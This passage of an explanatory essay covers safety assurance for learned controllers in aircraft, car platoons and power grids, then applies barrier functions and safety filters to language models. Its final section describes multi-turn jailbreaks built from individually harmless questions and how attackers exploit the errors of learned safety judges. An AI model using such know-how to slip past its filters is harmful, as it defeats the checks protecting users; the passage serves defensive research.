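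"Prevent collisions" ranks third among Auto GCAS's requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. All of these exclude states from X₀, the starting states in the guarantees described earlier. They reduce protection, but pilots who distrust the system may switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do this.

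The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the figures as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the type of accident that causes three quarters of F-16 deaths.

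Stability still matters in the backup controller. A car can end a manoeuvre safely by stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so designers may end the manoeuvre in a circle that the aircraft can fly indefinitely. Spacecraft designers use safe orbits. Such a circle or orbit is invariant but has no thickness, so any disturbance pushes the vehicle off it. For stability, the backup controller must also make the path attractive, so that the vehicle returns to it.

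The US Air Force used a similar arrangement when learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in a mock dogfight against a piloted jet in September 2023. A system from the 1990s monitors over 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, it disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that after the system disengages the controller, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That shows the AI behaved well on those flights, but the tests counted as low-risk because the protection was independent of the network.

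A Simplex monitor can act only on what it measures, so if it relies on a learned perception system that misses an obstacle, it won't switch to the backup controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the architecture to perception itself, pairing learned methods with verifiable ones. Running identical copies of the perception system doesn't help, because they share the same design faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends Simplex to controllers that include large pretrained models for perception, reasoning and planning. Its monitor computes which states the machine could soon reach, within the time available at each step. The backup can be simple enough to verify because it only has to keep the machine safe, not do the main controller's job.

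### What aviation rules ask for

There is no finished standard for certifying a learned component in an aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, cites guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and describes a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. Under these documents, a learned component goes through a development process with independent verification. The FAA's main document is a 2024 roadmap of principles and plans, not a rule. EASA opened its first proposed provisions on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025.

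EASA's 2024 guidance asks applicants to verify the "stability" of a trained model, but there the word means that small changes to the model's input cause only small changes to its output. This is a property of the network alone, and it is little guide to whether the control loop is stable. For the following car, the rules 0.16e + 0.16v and 0.16e − 0.16v are equally smooth, but the first stabilises the car, while the second makes its oscillations grow until it crashes.

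Older rules for the whole aircraft require evidence about the control loop. US and European rules for large aeroplanes, for instance, require short-period oscillations to be "heavily damped", whatever kind of controller is used. A manufacturer with a neural controller could show compliance through flight tests and analysis at many flight conditions, without providing a Lyapunov function.

Certificates for learned controllers have so far fallen well short of the standard that commercial aviation sets for the most serious failures. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives that threshold as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Using the neural supermartingales described earlier, researchers proved success probabilities of 90 to 93 per cent on small problems. This gap is a good reason to certify the monitor and the backup and treat the network as unproven. The standards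 body ASTM first published a practice for doing this, F3269, in 2017.

### When each car settles and the line does not

A line of cars is *string stable* if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from each car to the next. If it does grow, light braking at the front can bring traffic to a halt a kilometre back.

Suppose a whole line of cars uses the rule 0.16e + 0.16v, each following the one in front. Every car settles if its leader holds a steady speed, and a line of any finite length is exponentially stable. Now let the first car's speed vary slowly up and down. With p as the multiplier of e and d as the multiplier of v, the follower's speed varies by more than its leader's whenever

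(frequency in radians per second)² < 2p.

With p = 0.16, each car amplifies every oscillation slower than one cycle in 11 seconds. The worst case is a 16-second cycle, which each car amplifies by a factor of 2.7. If the first car's speed varies by 0.1 metres per second either way, the speeds of the next three vary by 0.27, 0.75 and 2.0. The third follower's 5-metre gap shrinks by as much as 4.6 metres, and the fourth follower hits the car in front.

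The multiplier d doesn't appear in the condition, and p must be positive for the car to keep its gap at all, so no choice of gains fixes the problem. When the leader slows down, the follower reacts late and the gap shrinks. To restore the same gap, the follower must drive more slowly than its leader for a while, so the next car faces a bigger drop in speed.

The cure is to let the desired gap shrink with speed. If it is 5 metres plus T seconds' worth of the follower's own speed, no oscillation grows as long as

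2dT + pT² ≥ 2.

With the original gains, T must be at least 2.7 seconds, which is an 85-metre gap at 30 metres per second. Raising d to 0.6 lowers this minimum to 1.4 seconds, though real cars need a larger T because their engines and brakes respond with a delay.

George Gunter and colleagues (2020), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, tested seven car models from the 2018 model year over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted a simple mathematical model with a delay to each car's behaviour, and all seven fitted models were string unstable. When they drove a line of identical cars, a 6 mph drop in speed at the front grew to 25 mph at the back, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged. These cars weren't necessarily dangerous, because a driver could brake and the gaps were much longer than 5 metres. But string instability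 reduces the margin that keeps cars apart, and a long enough line of cars eliminates it.

Reinforcement learning can instead help damp stop-and-go waves. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium put 100 partly automated cars, with controllers meant to do this, into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The learned policy used the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Its training rewarded low fuel use, and limits on the gap kept the car from falling far behind or following too closely. In simulations with under 5 per cent of cars controlled, the team found fuel savings of up to 20 per cent for all traffic in the worst congestion.

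Later results from the road are consistent with this. The team extracted vehicle paths from footage taken by cameras above the motorway and used them to estimate fuel use. In 2025 it reported that drivers near the controlled cars used roughly 15 to 20 per cent less fuel, and that speeds and accelerations varied less there. This suggests that waves weakened around those cars. The results don't measure string stability, because traffic varies by place and day, and the team couldn't repeat the same rush hour without the 100 cars.

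The trial also came without a proof. The network's inputs made the waves smaller on average, while separate limits, the cars' ordinary systems and the drivers guarded against collisions. As with the X-62A, learning improved performance, while other safeguards were responsible for invariance.

### A grid that recovers after the lights go out

An electricity grid runs at a nearly constant frequency, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe. If a power station fails, the remaining generators briefly supply more energy than they receive, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Batteries and other devices must then add power within seconds. Traditionally, the added power is proportional to the drop in frequency, but electronics allow almost any response, so researchers train neural networks to set the response.

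In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang design neural network controllers whose structure ensures stability. Each device measures only its local frequency, and its neural network always adds more power when the frequency is lower, whatever the network's weights.

A grid reduced to a single frequency shows why that is enough. Let w be the deviation from 50 hertz, D the power lost and u(w) an increasing function with u(0) = 0. A device that follows it supplies the power −u(w), so

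Mw' = −D − u(w),

where M measures the inertia of the spinning machines. If the frequency can settle at some w\*, then u(w\*) = −D. The function V = M(w − w\*)²/2 has the derivative

V' = −(w − w\*)(u(w) − u(w\*)),

which is negative everywhere except at w\*, because u is increasing. Cui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a network of generators with nonlinear power flows. On a simulated version of the New England grid, their controllers outperformed the best proportional response. The proof does need a w\* to exist. If the devices can supply 1 gigawatt between them and the grid has lost 1.5, no increasing function will help.

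The grid's invariance requirement limits how far the frequency can dip on the way to w\*. In Great Britain, relays begin to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 hertz to stop the frequency from falling further. On 9 August 2019, several generators tripped almost at once after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and the relays cut off about a million customers. The frequency returned to 50 hertz within about five minutes.

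That recovery included the power cut, so it is hard to say what the grid would have done without one. A small model separates the two requirements. Suppose the grid loses 1.5 gigawatts, M is 8 gigawatts per hertz per second, and devices supply 2 gigawatts for each hertz of deviation, after a lag. For any lag, this loop is stable and the frequency settles at 49.25 hertz.

| Lag of the devices | Lowest frequency | Relays disconnect customers? |
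|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 49.03 Hz | no |
| 10 seconds | 48.62 Hz | yes |

(The lowest frequency in the second row assumes that the relays do nothing.) A stability proof does not distinguish between the two rows. Cui and colleagues' training penalises the largest deviation, which favours networks that keep the dip shallow. But the penalty does not rule out a deep dip, and the proof sets no lower limit on the frequency.

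In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Daniel Tabas and Baosen Zhang (2022) first compute a set of states that the available power can keep invariant under every disturbance up to a stated size. They then build the network so that its actions never take the system out of this set. On a small simulated grid, the trained controller had a lower operating cost than a linear one with the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover a storm that takes out more generation than the designer allowed for. Grid operators plan for a largest loss in much the same way.

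The two requirements are closer together for voltage. Yuanyuan Shi and colleagues also use increasing functions for voltage control, and they define stability as convergence to the permitted range of voltages. This is close to what temporal logic calls region stability, so voltages may still be out of range at first.

### Text and conversations as trajectories

Language models enter control loops in two ways. In the first, the model helps run a machine, for example by turning an operator's instructions into settings for a conventional controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that such systems lose the formal guarantees that conventional predictive control retains. An engineer can recover some of these by adding a barrier function or a Simplex monitor around the machine, since neither depends on where the commands come from.

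The second way treats the model's output as the system. A language model produces text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and adding the token gives the next state. In *Human–AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac (2024) argue for including the people who talk to AI systems in this model, because harm often arises over a whole interaction. They propose specifying a *failure set*, the outcomes that must never occur, and using a safety filter to keep the joint system of person and AI out of it.

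Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue (2024) built a simple filter of this kind in *CBF-LLM*. A second language model scores the text so far, and the score h is positive if the text is acceptable. The filter allows a token only if

h(text with the token) − h(text now) ≥ −αh(text now),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This is the discrete-time barrier condition. If the score is now 0.8 and α is 0.25, the next token may not take it below 0.6. With α = 1 the filter only blocks tokens that would make the text unacceptable. Miyaoka and Inoue put such a filter on the Llama 3 model and found that it could keep text on the desired side of the score while reducing the number of interventions needed.

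*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the condition inside the model. Its state is the list of numbers that the network computes internally while it writes, and its barrier function is a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe states. When the condition fails, the method slightly corrects those numbers and the model continues writing.

In a conversation, a language model cannot control what the user writes next. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes today's moderation classifiers as rough approximations of safe sets, and notes that they cannot ensure forward invariance from one turn to the next. An attacker can exploit this by asking a series of questions that are each harmless by themselves. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu (2025)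 train a neural barrier function on the state of the whole dialogue and use it to filter out messages that would lead towards a harmful answer. In their tests on several language models, it defended against such attacks better than the safety training, prompts and small guard models they compared it with.

For plain text, the hard part is recognising harmful text. A model that has written nothing harmful can stop, and the text stays harmless, so almost every acceptable text is in the safe set. A car, by contrast, can be 8 metres behind the car in front and already certain to crash.

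Pandya and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) that refusing to act isn't always safe when a model acts in the world. If a driving agent stops giving commands at motorway speed, the car keeps moving. They find the largest safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but learn the value function by reinforcement learning instead of computing it on a grid. If the agent proposes an action that would take the system out of the set, the guardrail substitutes a safer one. In simulated driving and online shopping, these guardrails steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while largely preserving their task performance.

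The value function is learned, so the guarantee holds only if the function is right. Present verifiers can't check this for a language model, because its internal states have thousands of dimensions. Pandya and colleagues note in a footnote that one internal state of the agent may also correspond to several real situations, because the agent is uncertain about the world. If one situation is safe and another isn't, no function of the internal state can distinguish them.

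All of this work is about invariance. Stability has no accepted counterpart for language models. One reason is that text has no natural equilibrium. Each token makes the text longer, so no state ever recurs, and the text comes to rest only when it is finished. A model that always stopped immediately would therefore converge perfectly without producing anything useful.

Stability also requires a way to measure the distance between states. For text, the number of differing tokens is a poor measure, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, while two long answers with no sentence in common may mean the same thing. One can instead measure distance between a network's internal states, but that measure depends on the network, and a small distance needn't mean a small difference in effect. Invariance avoids this problem because it only requires separating acceptable states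 from unacceptable ones. Barrier functions also use a margin, but rescaling a barrier function h doesn't change which states it marks as acceptable.

One could define stability through the score h by requiring it to return to a high value after a hostile message lowers it. This would be stability of a set, and it would be useful if a conversation should recover instead of ending. But the same learned judge would then determine both the set and the distance to it.

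A learned judge is weaker than the corresponding part of a physical guarantee. A ruler can show whether two cars have touched, but whether a paragraph helps someone to commit fraud depends on context, and a classifier trained on examples will sometimes get it wrong. If the judge passes one harmful text in a thousand, and its errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one harmful text gets through in a thousand attempts. Attackers do better than that because they look for the errors. The text can therefore be harmful even when the barrier condition holds at every token and the trajectory never leaves the set h ≥ 0.

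Failure is easier to verify for the shopping and driving agents, because a bank balance or the distance to the next car can define it without a judge. Each agent's estimate of how close it is to failure is still learned, but an engineer can check afterwards whether the failure occurred.
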